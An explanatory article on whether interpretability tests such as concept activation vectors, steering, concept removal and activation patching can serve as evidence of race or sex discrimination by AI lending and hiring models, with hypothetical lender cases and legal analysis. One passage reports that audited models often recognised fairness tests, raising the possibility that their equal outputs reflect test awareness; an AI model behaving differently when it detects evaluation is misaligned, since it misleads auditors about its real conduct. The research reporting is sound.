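# Concept-sensitivity tests as evidence in anti-discrimination audits of AI systems

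## What these tests are asked to prove

In a concept-sensitivity test, an auditor looks for a pattern in an AI model's internal activity that appears to represent a concept such as race or sex, changes the strength of that pattern, and measures how much the model's output changes. Researchers first built these tests to find out what a model responds to when it classifies an image or a text. Some now propose using them to audit systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job or a university place. Many countries' laws forbid basing such decisions on race or sex. Whether the test results can help prove that a decision was unlawful depends as much on what each body of law means by discrimination as on how the models work.

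### The tests

A protected attribute is a characteristic that the law forbids as a basis for certain decisions. The list varies by statute. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main United States law against discrimination in lending, covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. Other statutes cover disability. An anti-discrimination audit is a structured check of whether a decision system treats people worse because of a protected attribute, or harms one group more than another. A lender may audit its own system, or a regulator or a plaintiff's expert may do it.

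Most audits of language models use output tests, in which the auditor sees only the system's inputs and outputs. The Stanford AI Lab's guide to discrimination law for machine-learning researchers describes a clean example by Datta and colleagues, who opened 1,000 fresh browser sessions, divided them at random, and set the gender in Google's ad settings to male in one group and female in the other. All the browsers then visited the same hundred employment websites. Afterwards, Google showed a career-change advertisement 1,816 times to the male group and 311 times to the female group. Only the gender setting differed between the groups, so it must have caused the gap, but an auditor cannot tell from the counts whether Google's model or the advertiser's own targeting was responsible.

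The result of an output test depends on what the auditor chooses to vary. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, had language models judge 1,000 loan applicants' profiles as good or bad credit risks. When they changed the stated gender, the average probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave to "bad" moved by 0.7 percentage points. When they left gender unstated and inserted strongly male or female first names, it moved by 4.3 points, to men's disadvantage in both cases. An auditor who had changed only the stated gender would have reported almost no bias. A text can signal sex or race through many words at once, and no auditor can list them all.

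A concept-sensitivity test tries to get round this by leaving the words alone. A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers and recalculates them in layer after layer until it reaches an answer. The numbers at any one layer fix a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Suppose an auditor feeds in two sets of texts that differ in a concept, say pairs of applications with names common among Black and among white Americans, and takes the average point for each set. The line from one average to the other is a concept direction. The auditor can then add a multiple of that direction to the model's activity while it reads a new application, which is steering, or delete whatever part of the activity lies along the direction, which is removal. (There are several ways to find a direction and to score the result; the formulas can wait.)

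To use this method, an auditor needs access to the model's internals, which applicants and journalists rarely have. The Alan Turing Institute's *Concept Activation Vectors*, a short guide to one family of these tests, warns that the method assumes a concept lies along a straight line in the model's activation space, which may not hold for every concept. It also warns that the results depend heavily on the layer the auditor picks.

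### What the law forbids

United States law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment, which lawyers usually call intentional discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice harms one group disproportionately and without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it. In European Union and United Kingdom law, the counterpart to disparate impact is called indirect discrimination, and direct discrimination is less favourable treatment on grounds of a protected attribute. Direct discrimination resembles disparate treatment, but the claimant does not have to prove intent to discriminate, which could matter a good deal when a machine made the decision.

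American courts often read the words "because of" as requiring but-for causation, meaning that the outcome would have been different had the attribute been different. *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch, applies that reading to lending. According to the opinion, a decision made without regard to race would come out the same way if the applicant's race were different. Concept-sensitivity tests are attractive as evidence because they appear to make the same comparison, by removing race from the model and checking whether the decision changes. Altering numbers inside a model is different from altering an applicant's race, though, and a good part of the dispute is about how much that difference matters.

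### Three lenders

In a hypothetical example, three mortgage lenders each have a language model read application letters and approve or deny the loans. The lenders remove names from the letters, and no letter states the applicant's race, but a reader could often guess it from the neighbourhoods, schools, employers and churches mentioned. Each lender keeps its applicants' race in a separate file that the model never sees, so an auditor can compare approval rates by race. Nobody at any of the lenders told the model to consider race or knew that it might.

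| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | What the auditor finds inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 30% | 22% | Removal of the race direction changes the rates to 29% and 28% |
| Case B | 27% | 27% | Strong steering along the race direction turns most approvals into denials |
| Case C | 30% | 22% | Removal of the race direction changes nothing |

In Case A, suppose 1,000 people of each race apply. The model approves 300 white and 220 Black applicants. With the race direction removed, it approves 290 and 280. The altered model would therefore approve at least 60 Black applicants whom the original rejected, and the auditor can identify them by running every letter with and without the race direction. Something like this happens in real models. Cyberey and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and Tan, who intervened on the part of a model's activity that carried race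 and reduced biased decisions more than they could by prompting the model. But Nguyen and Tan found only limited evidence that the same intervention would work across different tasks.

Case B has a close real counterpart. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma-3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a name associated with white or Black Americans. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs, favouring the white-associated name in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10, which is what chance would produce. They then took 32 approved applications with white-associated names and steered the model towards its internal pattern for Black-associated names. When they steered the middle layers at the strongest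 setting, forty times the average difference between the two patterns, almost all the approvals became denials. So the model has an internal difference between the two groups of names that can turn approvals into denials if an experimenter amplifies it enough. It is much harder to say whether that counts against a lender who never amplifies it.

Case C might be like the hypothetical lender in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, by Banks, Charles and colleagues. The lender's model never receives race but learns that people who shop at certain stores or live in certain districts default more often. Such a model could produce the whole gap without forming any internal summary of race. Alternatively, the auditor may have picked a poor direction and removed something other than race. The figures in the table are consistent with both explanations.

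An output test cannot tell Case A from Case C because the approval rates are identical. Rewriting the letters does not obviously help. If the auditor changes the neighbourhood in every letter, both models may change their decisions, in Case A because the neighbourhood suggests the applicant's race and in Case C because it suggests the value of the house. An auditor might be able to separate the two cases without looking inside the models by varying every cue to race together, and nothing else, but no one has a list of all those cues. The lender in Case B easily passes an output test.

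For decades, the difference between Case A and Case C mattered less in American lending law than it does now. Federal regulators and some lower courts accepted disparate-impact claims, which rest on effects rather than intent, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so an unexplained gap of eight points could start a case against either lender. In 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped disparate impact under the Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026), and the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Act had never allowed such claims. Civil-rights and community groups are challenging the bureau's rule in court, as Rouzer reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). While the rule stands, a federal regulator acting against either lender under the Act needs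 to show that race was a reason for the denials. Banks et al. think this is close to hopeless for complex AI systems, whose workings rarely support any inference about what a person intended. A test that appears to separate Case A from Case C is therefore much more useful as evidence than it was before 2026.

### From a measurement to a finding

To get from "the output moved when the auditor changed this direction" to "this lender discriminated", five things have to be true.

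1. The direction stands for the attribute. Cyberey and colleagues found their race direction by contrasting texts in African American Language with texts in mainstream English. A direction found that way could carry dialect, or class, or region, along with race or instead of it.
2. The model uses the direction on real applicants. Steering at forty times the normal difference establishes what the model could do under pressure. It leaves open what the model does on an ordinary day, which is the weak point in Case B.
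3. Someone is treated worse as a result. In Case A the auditor can point to at least 60 people in every 1,000 Black applicants. In Case B there is so far nobody to point to.
4. The law calls that "because of" the attribute. The Office of Legal Counsel holds that the attribute must be "a conscious factor in the creditor's decision". Nobody at the lender in Case A was conscious of anything of the kind. A European court, which does not ask for intent, might see the same facts differently.
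5. A court or regulator will accept the measurement.

Strong evidence for one of the five claims does not make up for weak evidence for another. To illustrate, if each claim independently had an 80% chance of being true, all five would be true only about a third of the time. Papers on these tests often establish one or two of the claims very well and then present the others as though they followed.

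The last requirement, acceptance, needs unpacking, because lawyers mean at least four different things when they ask whether something counts as evidence.

Evidence is relevant if it makes some fact that matters to the case more or less likely. In American federal courts, any tendency to do so is enough. The removal result in Case A would probably qualify, since it somewhat raises the likelihood that race influenced the denials.

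Evidence is admissible if the judge will let it into the case at all. Much relevant evidence never gets that far. A concept-sensitivity test would normally come in through an expert witness, and in federal court the side calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Here the choice of layer, the choice of example texts and the error rate stop being technical footnotes. (A regulator deciding whom to investigate is under no such rule and can act on much less.)

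Evidence may also be enough to shift the burden, so that the other side has to answer. The Stanford AI Lab's guide sets out the sequence that American law uses for disparate treatment in employment. The complainant first presents enough evidence to support the allegation, which lawyers call a prima facie case. The employer may then rebut it, for instance by giving a lawful reason for the decision, and the complainant can reply that the reason is a pretext for discrimination. Many American courts have adopted this sequence for lending cases. In the United States, only the duty to come forward with a reason shifts, and the complainant still has to persuade the court. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, once the facts suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove that there was none, so the same removal result could help a complainant far more there than in the United States.

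Finally, evidence may be enough to win the case. In an ordinary American civil case, that means persuading the judge or jury that discrimination more likely than not took place, and British courts use much the same standard. A single piece of evidence is rarely enough. According to the Stanford guide, statistics alone will not normally prove an individual case of disparate treatment, and there is no obvious reason why a statistic from inside a model should prove more than one from outside. The lender in Case A could accept every figure in the table and still argue that the so-called race direction tracks neighbourhood poverty. In an American court, the applicant would then have to show that it does not.

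## How a model's sensitivity to a concept is measured

In Case A the auditor deleted a race direction, and in Case B the auditor pushed along one. A lender could pass either test and fail the other, because the two tests compare the model's actual decisions with different hypothetical ones. Auditors can also use several other methods, and experts tend to call all of their results the model's "sensitivity" to race. A court has to know how the auditor produced such a number before it can decide what the number proves.

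### Testing with Concept Activation Vectors

A saliency map is a common way to explain an image classifier's answer. It scores each pixel by how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. If a classifier labels the people in photographs as doctors, the map may highlight the face. But the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that people usually want to know whether a concept such as "woman" mattered, and no pixel represents that concept.

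Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method for measuring this, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. Nobody has to have labelled the concept in the model's training data, because the auditor defines it with examples. For a loan model, the procedure would go like this:

1. Collect texts that express the concept and a set of random texts. (For one image concept, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.)
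2. Run all the texts through the model and record its activity at one chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier to those records. This is a flat boundary with the concept texts on one side and the random texts on the other, as far as possible.
4. Take the vector at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the concept texts, and scale it to length one. This is the concept activation vector, *v*.
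5. For each loan application, calculate how fast the approval score would change if the model's activity moved a tiny distance along *v*.

The last step is a directional derivative. If $f(x)$ is the layer's activity for application $x$, and $h$ is the rest of the model, which turns that activity into an approval score, then the sensitivity is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $\nabla h$, the gradient, lists how fast the score rises or falls as each number in the layer goes up.

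Suppose the layer holds two numbers instead of several thousand. For one applicant the gradient is (0.5, −1.0), so the score rises when the first number goes up and falls twice as fast when the second does. If the concept activation vector *v* is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 0.5 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = −0.5. Suppose the applicant's score is 0.4, which the logistic formula converts to an approval probability of about 60%. Moving one unit along *v* should lower the score to −0.1 and the probability to about 48%, so a lender that approves everyone above 50% would turn this applicant down.

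That prediction is a linear approximation. The derivative strictly describes an infinitely small step, and the slope may change over a larger one. The predicted difference between groups also depends on how far apart they are. If letters from Black and white applicants lie 0.1 units apart on average, a derivative of −0.5 predicts a difference of about one percentage point. If they lie five units apart, it predicts a huge difference. An expert who reports S without that distance has not shown how large the predicted difference is.

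Kim and colleagues reported the share of inputs for which S is positive as their main result, rather than the individual derivatives. A share near 1 means that the concept pushes the score up for almost every input, and a share near 0 means that it almost never does. The share is easy to read, but it does not reflect the size of the derivatives. Suppose that 30 of 100 applications have positive derivatives and 70 have negative ones, so that the share is 0.30. If each of the 70 is −0.001, a full unit along *v* lowers a 60% chance of approval by about two hundredths of a percentage point. If each is −0.5, the share is still 0.30, but the same change lowers the chance by twelve percentage points.

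An alternative is to average the derivatives, which *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes as the magnitude version of the score. But an average can also hide an effect. If 50 applications have a derivative of +0.5 and 50 have −0.5, the average is zero and the share of positive derivatives is 0.5, so both versions of the score indicate no effect even though the model's output is sensitive to the concept for every application. An auditor looking for individual victims would do better to publish the whole distribution of derivatives.

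Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues refit the classifier about 500 times, each time with a new batch of random examples, and discarded the concept unless its average share differed significantly from 0.5. This removed at least one false result, in which dots had appeared to matter for recognising zebras. However, the reruns vary only the random examples, so they don't test whether a different set of concept examples would lead to the same result. Using 500 runs can also make a trivial effect statistically significant. If the share typically varies by 0.05 between runs, an average of 0.51 is more than four standard errors from 0.5.

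*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a derivative is close to zero, as with borderline concepts, its sign can flip from one run to the next however many examples the auditor collects. The paper replaces each yes-or-no vote with a graded one. In the recommended version, each input contributes the probability that its true derivative is positive, given the noise in estimating *v*. An estimate of zero counts as 0.5, and an estimate one standard error above zero counts as 0.84. This deals with the sign flips but only partly accounts for the derivative's size. A very precisely estimated derivative of −0.001 still counts almost the same as one of −0.5.

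Kim and colleagues checked TCAV against a known answer. They trained four networks on pictures with captions printed in them, then removed the captions to measure how much each network relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched these measurements. Fifty people using saliency maps for the same networks picked the more important concept 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. However, a printed caption is a much more clearly defined concept than race. For race, an auditor would probably use what Kim and colleagues call a relative vector, which is made by contrasting examples of two concepts, such as texts associated with Black and with white Americans, instead of contrasting examples of one concept with random material.

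### Steering

Steering takes a real step along the concept direction instead of estimating the effect of an infinitely small one:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

In this formula, *h* is the activity at the chosen layer and λ is the strength of the push. The auditor usually applies the push to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the application. The direction is typically the difference between the averages for two sets of texts, which Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) call a difference-of-means vector in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. Schnoor and colleagues list the same calculation among the ways to compute a concept activation vector, so the two techniques can use the same vector and differ only in what the auditor does with it.

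If *v* is the plain difference between the averages for two groups, then λ = 1 moves an application by the typical gap between the groups. The experiment behind Case B used settings up to λ = 40. The test compares the model's actual decision with the one it would have made if its internal pattern had been shifted that far toward the other group's. A derivative cannot replace this test for a shift as large as λ = 40. In the worked example, if the slope stayed at −0.5 throughout, moving forty units along *v* would take the score from 0.4 to −19.6, an approval probability of about three in a billion, but there is no reason to expect the slope to stay constant.

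A plain push has the drawback that applications start from different places. A letter that mentions a historically Black college may already lie well along the race direction, so the same push takes it further than a letter with no such cue. Cyberey and colleagues deal with this by first moving every application to a neutral point. They strip explicit statements of the attribute from the text and measure how far the activity lies along the direction, relative to the average for a set of neutral texts. They subtract that distance, ρ, and only then push:

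$$h' = (h - \rho \hat{v}) + \lambda v$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length one, and *v* is the same direction scaled to a range described below. They run the model at eleven values of λ, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, fit a straight line to the outputs, and use its slope as their sensitivity score. For gender, negative values of λ steer towards male and positive values towards female.

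It's easy to misread a slope. If the probability of a "bad risk" verdict falls by three percentage points per unit of λ, the two ends of the range differ by six points, so an auditor who compares the slope with a gap between male and female names has to say which of the two figures is in play. A slope can also be zero when the model responds strongly. If approval stands at 60% in the middle of the range and 50% at both ends, the best straight line is flat. (Cyberey and colleagues note that starting from the neutral point changes the height of the line but not its slope. That holds only when the response is close to straight.)

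The range of settings needs checking against the inputs being audited. Cyberey and colleagues scale *v* so that −1 to 1 covers the strength of the concept in a separate collection of texts, which for race were mainly examples of dialect. They acknowledge that such a collection may not represent the inputs in a real audit. If all of a lender's letters, with names removed, fall between −0.1 and 0.1 on this scale, then ten of the eleven settings lie outside the range of those letters, and the slope almost entirely describes the model's behaviour at concept strengths that the letters never reach.

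Researchers have not settled how much this matters. Mishra and colleagues prove that, almost surely, no text puts a model in exactly the state that steering produces. Possible texts are countable, so they lead to only countably many points in a continuous space of states, and a shifted point has zero probability of landing on one of them. The theorem is less damaging to an audit than it sounds, because it applies equally to a push of 0.01 and a push of 40, and a state that no text reproduces exactly may still be extremely close to one that a text does produce.

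The more useful concern is how far steering moves a model's activity from its usual range. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models a trained network's usual activity as lying near a curved surface, and its outputs as becoming less reliable as steering moves the activity further from that surface. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), researchers gave models puzzles such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line took the model's outputs through patterns far from its normal ones, while steering along a curve fitted to the model's own activity changed the outputs in an orderly way.

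A model outside its usual range can also produce the expected answer through computations it doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harmless departures, which don't affect later layers, from pernicious ones, which activate pathways that ordinary inputs leave dormant. It cites experiments that multiplied features by up to fifteen as interventions that might go too far. If the intervention in Case B activates a dormant pathway, the resulting denials are not evidence of how the lender treats real applicants. An auditor can reduce this risk by first plotting where real applications lie along the direction and then keeping λ within that range.

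### Removal

Removal compares the model's actual decision with the one it would have made without access to the concept. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this comparison in *Amnesic Probing* to correct a common mistake. Researchers had been training small classifiers, called probes, to read a property off a model's activity, and inferred from a probe's success that the model used the property. In BERT, an early language model, a probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. But when Elazar and colleagues deleted this information, BERT predicted words just as well as before. So an expert can't establish that a lender's model relies on race just by showing that a probe can read race off the model's activity.

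The simplest way to remove a concept is projection, which subtracts the activity's component along the concept's direction. In the two-number example, suppose the applicant's activity is (2.0, 1.0). Its component along *v* is 2.0 units long, and subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *v*. The score falls by 0.5 for each unit along *v*, so removing two units should raise it from 0.4 to 1.4, and the approval probability from 60% to about 80%.

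That looks like a dramatic finding, but zero on this axis is simply where the model's coordinates happen to start, and it need not represent an applicant of no particular race. Suppose Black applicants' letters average 2.1 along *v* and white applicants' letters 1.5. Our applicant, at 2.0, is fairly typical, and zero is far from both groups. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, use a gentler edit that moves every input to the midpoint between the group averages, here 1.8:

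$$h' = h - (h \cdot v - b)\,v$$

where *b* is the midpoint. The applicant now moves only 0.2 units, and the approval probability rises from 60% to 62%. One auditor would report a twenty-point effect of race and the other a two-point effect, for the same applicant, model and direction. Karvonen and Marks had a practical reason for their choice: in early trials, setting the race and gender directions to zero left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, though two other models coped. An expert witness who has "removed race" should therefore say what took its place.

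Deleting one direction may leave race readable from others. Elazar and colleagues trained a classifier to detect the property, deleted the direction it relied on, and repeated this on what remained until no linear classifier did appreciably better than guessing the most common answer. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) reaches the same goal in a single calculation. It relies on a theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activity is the same for every group. The calculation rescales the activity so that it varies equally in all directions, deletes the part that correlates with the concept, and reverses the rescaling. Of all the edits that meet this condition using a linear transformation plus a constant shift, this one changes the activity least. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that for a concept with two values,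 it deletes at most one direction after the rescaling.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and the later layers of a language model are not linear. If half of one group's letters lie at −1 and half at +1 along some axis, and the other group's all lie at 0, the averages are equal and the theorem holds, but anything that can compute distance from zero can separate the groups perfectly. The model may also work out race again from the words at a later layer. Concept scrubbing, a method from the LEACE paper, is meant to limit this by erasing the concept at each layer in turn. In Case C, where removal changed nothing, the result would be weak evidence that race played no part if the auditor had deleted only one direction at one layer.

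A positive result also needs controls, since any kind of damage can change a model's decisions. Elazar and colleagues compared each deletion with the deletion of the same number of random directions. When they deleted information about grammatical relations, BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 7%. That required deleting 738 directions, and deleting 738 random ones lowered accuracy to 12%, so most of the drop would probably have happened whichever directions were deleted. For the names of people and places, accuracy fell to 83% after the deletion and only to 93% after the random control, so most of that drop seems to come from losing the information itself.

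A random control is a much weaker test in a race audit, which may delete only one direction, because deleting even 36 random directions lowered BERT's accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. A more demanding control would delete directions for concepts correlated with race, such as neighbourhood poverty, and check whether the approval rates in Case A change as much. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the deleted property back to the model as an explicit label, retrained the final layers, and checked whether accuracy recovered. This shows whether the deletion also removed other information, but a lender could fairly object that the retrained model is not the one that made the decisions.

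### Activation patching and mediation

In steering and removal, the auditor chooses the model's new activations. Activation patching instead overwrites some activations during a run with ones saved from a run on another real input, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They note that the technique is also called interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis, so two expert reports that appear to use different methods may be using the same one.

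*PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with three runs of a model. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" in the first run, and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" in the second. The third run repeats the Colosseum sentence, but researchers replace the model's activity at one layer and one word with activity saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards Paris, the saved activity was enough to carry the difference between the two sentences. Researchers normally repeat this over many layers, words and pairs of sentences.

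An auditor could run the model on two loan letters that differ only in the church the applicant attends, one a historically Black church and the other not. The auditor would then replace the activity of one internal part on the first letter with its activity on the second, and check whether the decision changes. To test race specifically, the auditor can swap only the component of the activity along the race direction. A more elaborate method, Distributed Alignment Search, learns which part of the activity to swap by training on cases where the experimenter knows what the output should become. According to Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan used this method to find the representation of race in a study of biased decisions.

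Researchers can use patching to split an effect by the route it takes, which statisticians call mediation analysis. In medicine, a researcher might ask how much of a drug's benefit comes through lower blood pressure and how much comes in other ways. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied this approach to language models, measuring how much of their gender bias comes through individual neurons and attention heads (components that pass information between words).

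Suppose that changing the church in a letter lowers the probability of approval from 60% to 50%. The auditor restores the original church and patches in only the race component from the changed letter, and the probability falls from 60% to 53%. The auditor then changes the church but holds the race component at its original value, and the probability falls from 60% to 58%. So seven points of the effect pass through the race component and two bypass it. The two figures don't have to add up to ten, because parts of a model interact. This test could separate Cases A and C, which ordinary rewriting of letters could not. In Case A, a good part of the effect of a changed neighbourhood should pass through the race component. In Case C, none of it should if the model has no internal summary of race. These interpretations depend on whether the component does represent race.

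Grant and colleagues show that patching can put a model into an unnatural state even though every patched value comes from a real input. If a model's normal activity fills a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. They prove that, for almost any shape of normal activity, mixing coordinates in this way will eventually produce a point outside it. They also measure shifts away from normal activity in three widely used methods, but stress that a shift does not by itself invalidate a result.

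*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that patching results also depend on how the output is scored and how the contrasting input is constructed. It found tentative signs that some ways of corrupting an input make a model behave abnormally, and it recommends replacing words with comparable words. A model may also hold the same information in several places, in which case replacing one copy changes nothing even though the model uses that copy every time. An unchanged output is therefore ambiguous, although PatchLens takes it to mean that the information is elsewhere in the model.

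### Input swaps and feature-influence scores

An input swap is the most common kind of output test. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave a model identical résumés under different names, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with human employers. A swap produces only internal states that a text can produce. However, it doesn't show which feature of the text caused any change in the output, since a name can suggest class, age or religion as well as race.

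Auditors can also run swaps on a very large scale. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models with more than 24,000 paired job postings each. Among OpenAI's models, the racial gap went from 2.12 percentage points in favour of white applicants in a 2023 model to 0.61 points in favour of Black applicants in a 2024 model, and then to no detectable gap in 2026. An audit of any kind therefore applies only to the version that the auditor tested. Internal methods require extra work for each new version, because a concept direction belongs to one model's activity space and the auditor has to find and validate it again.

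Feature-influence scores rank the inputs by how much each contributes to the output. Saliency maps are one kind. Another is the first-order Sobol' index, which is the share of the variation in the output that one input variable accounts for by itself:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[y \mid x_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

In Cyberey and colleagues' credit task, the index for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.33 for credit history and 0.28 for length of employment. This index cannot measure the influence of race on the three lenders' models, because race is not an input. It might show that neighbourhood matters a great deal, but that could be true in both Case A and Case C.

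Cyberey and colleagues instead used the index to check whether steering for gender disturbs the influence of legitimate variables. Steering changed the leading indices by at most 0.01, while inserting first names changed them by up to 0.07. This is decent evidence that steering leaves the rest of the decision alone. But if steering lowered every applicant's score by the same amount, the variances in the formula would not change, and neither would the index. The check would therefore miss a steering direction that represented poverty as well as gender, for example, and penalised every applicant equally for it.

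| Method | What the auditor compares with the actual decision | Access needed | Scope | Distance from real applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | The decision after a tiny shift towards the concept | Activations and gradients | Local; the share or average pools many applications | Almost none |
| Steering | The decision after a shift of a chosen size | Read and change activations | One application at a time, usually averaged | Grows with the strength of the push |
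| Slope from a neutral point | Decisions at a series of set strengths of the concept | Read and change activations | Average over the range and over applications | Depends on how the range fits the real applications |
| Removal | The decision without access to the concept | Read and change activations | One application at a time, usually averaged | Small for a midpoint edit, possibly large for deletion to zero |
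| Patching | The decision if one part had responded to a different text | Read and change activations | One pair of texts and one part of the model | Real values, sometimes in unreal combinations |
| Input swap | The decision on a different text | Inputs and outputs | One pair of texts, usually averaged | None inside the model, though the text may be implausible |
| Sobol' index | Decisions as one input variable changes | Inputs and outputs | Average over all applications | None, if the combinations of variables are realistic |

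Combining the methods gives stronger evidence. Karvonen and Marks ran input swaps on hiring models twice, first on the unmodified models and then with the race and gender directions set to their midpoints, and the gaps largely disappeared in the second run. The first run shows that realistic texts produce a gap, which steering cannot establish. The second indicates that the gap depends on a particular internal direction, which an auditor could not learn from swaps alone. An auditor with full access to the model in Case A could run the same test with pairs of letters. In Case B, the swap finds no gap for removal to reduce, so the only remaining evidence is how the model's output changes under steering.

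## When internal sensitivity and actual decisions disagree

In Case B, steering turns most approvals into denials, yet the model approves the two groups at the same rate. Both results can be true because a model can have high latent sensitivity but no realised reliance. Latent sensitivity, which steering measures, is how much decisions would change if the model's internal representation of race changed by an amount the auditor chooses. Realised reliance, which a name swap measures, is how much decisions change in response to the differences that applications actually contain.

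Equal outputs are now common, at least in tests that vary only the name. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five current models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the estimated gap between Black and white candidates was 0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error excluded gaps larger than about half a point.

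Some of that equality might be due to the models recognising that they were being tested. When they had to rank four copies of one application under different names, they always declared a tie, and in a separate session they usually identified the request as a test of fairness or bias. But they also declared ties between applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. A disguised version of the ranking test, which the models rarely recognised unprompted, also showed no significant gap.

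### Trials and credit scores

Cyberey and colleagues compared steering with input swaps on four simulated tasks: criminal trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical exam questions. They used small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, some with extra training on legal, financial or medical text. On admissions and medicine, both methods usually found differences of less than one percentage point, which is reassuring because a method that found large effects on every task would be useless.

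The two measures were further apart in the credit results. For Llama-3.1-8B, changing the stated gender had produced a gap of only 0.7 points, but the steering score was 5.1 points per unit of λ, also to men's disadvantage. The measures differed most in the trials, where the only evidence in each case was a sentence spoken by the defendant in either African American Language or mainstream English. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, convicted speakers of African American Language 2.9 points more often, but its steering score was 19.7 points per unit of λ.

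Cyberey and colleagues then tried a second version of each method. They stated the defendant's race outright in the second input swap, and they built the second race direction from texts in which people wrote either as themselves or in the voice of someone of another race. The table gives the effect on conviction rates in percentage points, where a positive number means more convictions for Black defendants. The steering figures are per unit of λ.

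| Model | Swap of dialect | Swap of stated race | Steering, direction from dialect | Steering, direction from identity texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

The two steering columns always agree in sign, which Cyberey and colleagues count in favour of their method. The two input swaps don't always agree. For Saul-7B, the dialect swap shows a disadvantage for Black defendants, while the stated-race swap shows a much larger advantage. Steering is therefore the more consistent method here, but it is not consistent enough to produce a number for use in court, because Saul-7B's score fell from 19.66 to 4.62 when the direction came from other texts and another layer.

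The table also gives some reason to doubt that the steering scores are accurate, even if they are consistent. All four models convicted less often when the prompt called the defendant Black, so steering and the stated-race swap have opposite signs in every row. Steering and the dialect swap have opposite signs in three of the four rows. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the models often linked a dialect sentence with a group other than the one on its label. Training may also have made models' responses more cautious when a prompt mentions race openly. Vohra and Ravikiran cite earlier work in which models responded more favorably to a stated race than to the same information carried indirectly. An expert who had only the steering scores would have predicted the wrong direction for most of the actual gaps.

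The best evidence for steering comes from a check on gender in the credit task. Cyberey and colleagues added first names to the applications and used United States birth records to find the percentage of babies with each name who were girls. A name's position along the gender direction correlated with that percentage at between 0.7 and 0.82, so the direction does track real naming patterns. Llama-3.1-8B's gap of 4.3 points comes from this check, using names given to only one sex, and is close to the steering score. Fin-Llama3, a finance model, provides even stronger evidence. An ordinary output test, which stated the applicant's gender, suggested a bias of 1.1 points against women, but steering suggested a bias against men, and the test with names confirmed it.

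The check has limits. Llama-3.1-8B's gap fell from 4.3 points to 1.3 when the sample also included names that parents give to the other sex up to a tenth of the time. The steering score is a slope, so the full steering range corresponds to about ten points, more than twice the gap that even the most strongly gendered names produced. The check also covered only gender, so it does little to settle the conflicting signs for race.

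### Inside a mortgage model

In a similar experiment, the one behind Case B, Tripathy and Buckmann gave Gemma-3-12B applications listing a name, credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. The model had to answer with one of two letters, one for approval and the other for denial. They found nearly identical approval rates and no significant difference in how strongly the model preferred one letter to the other.

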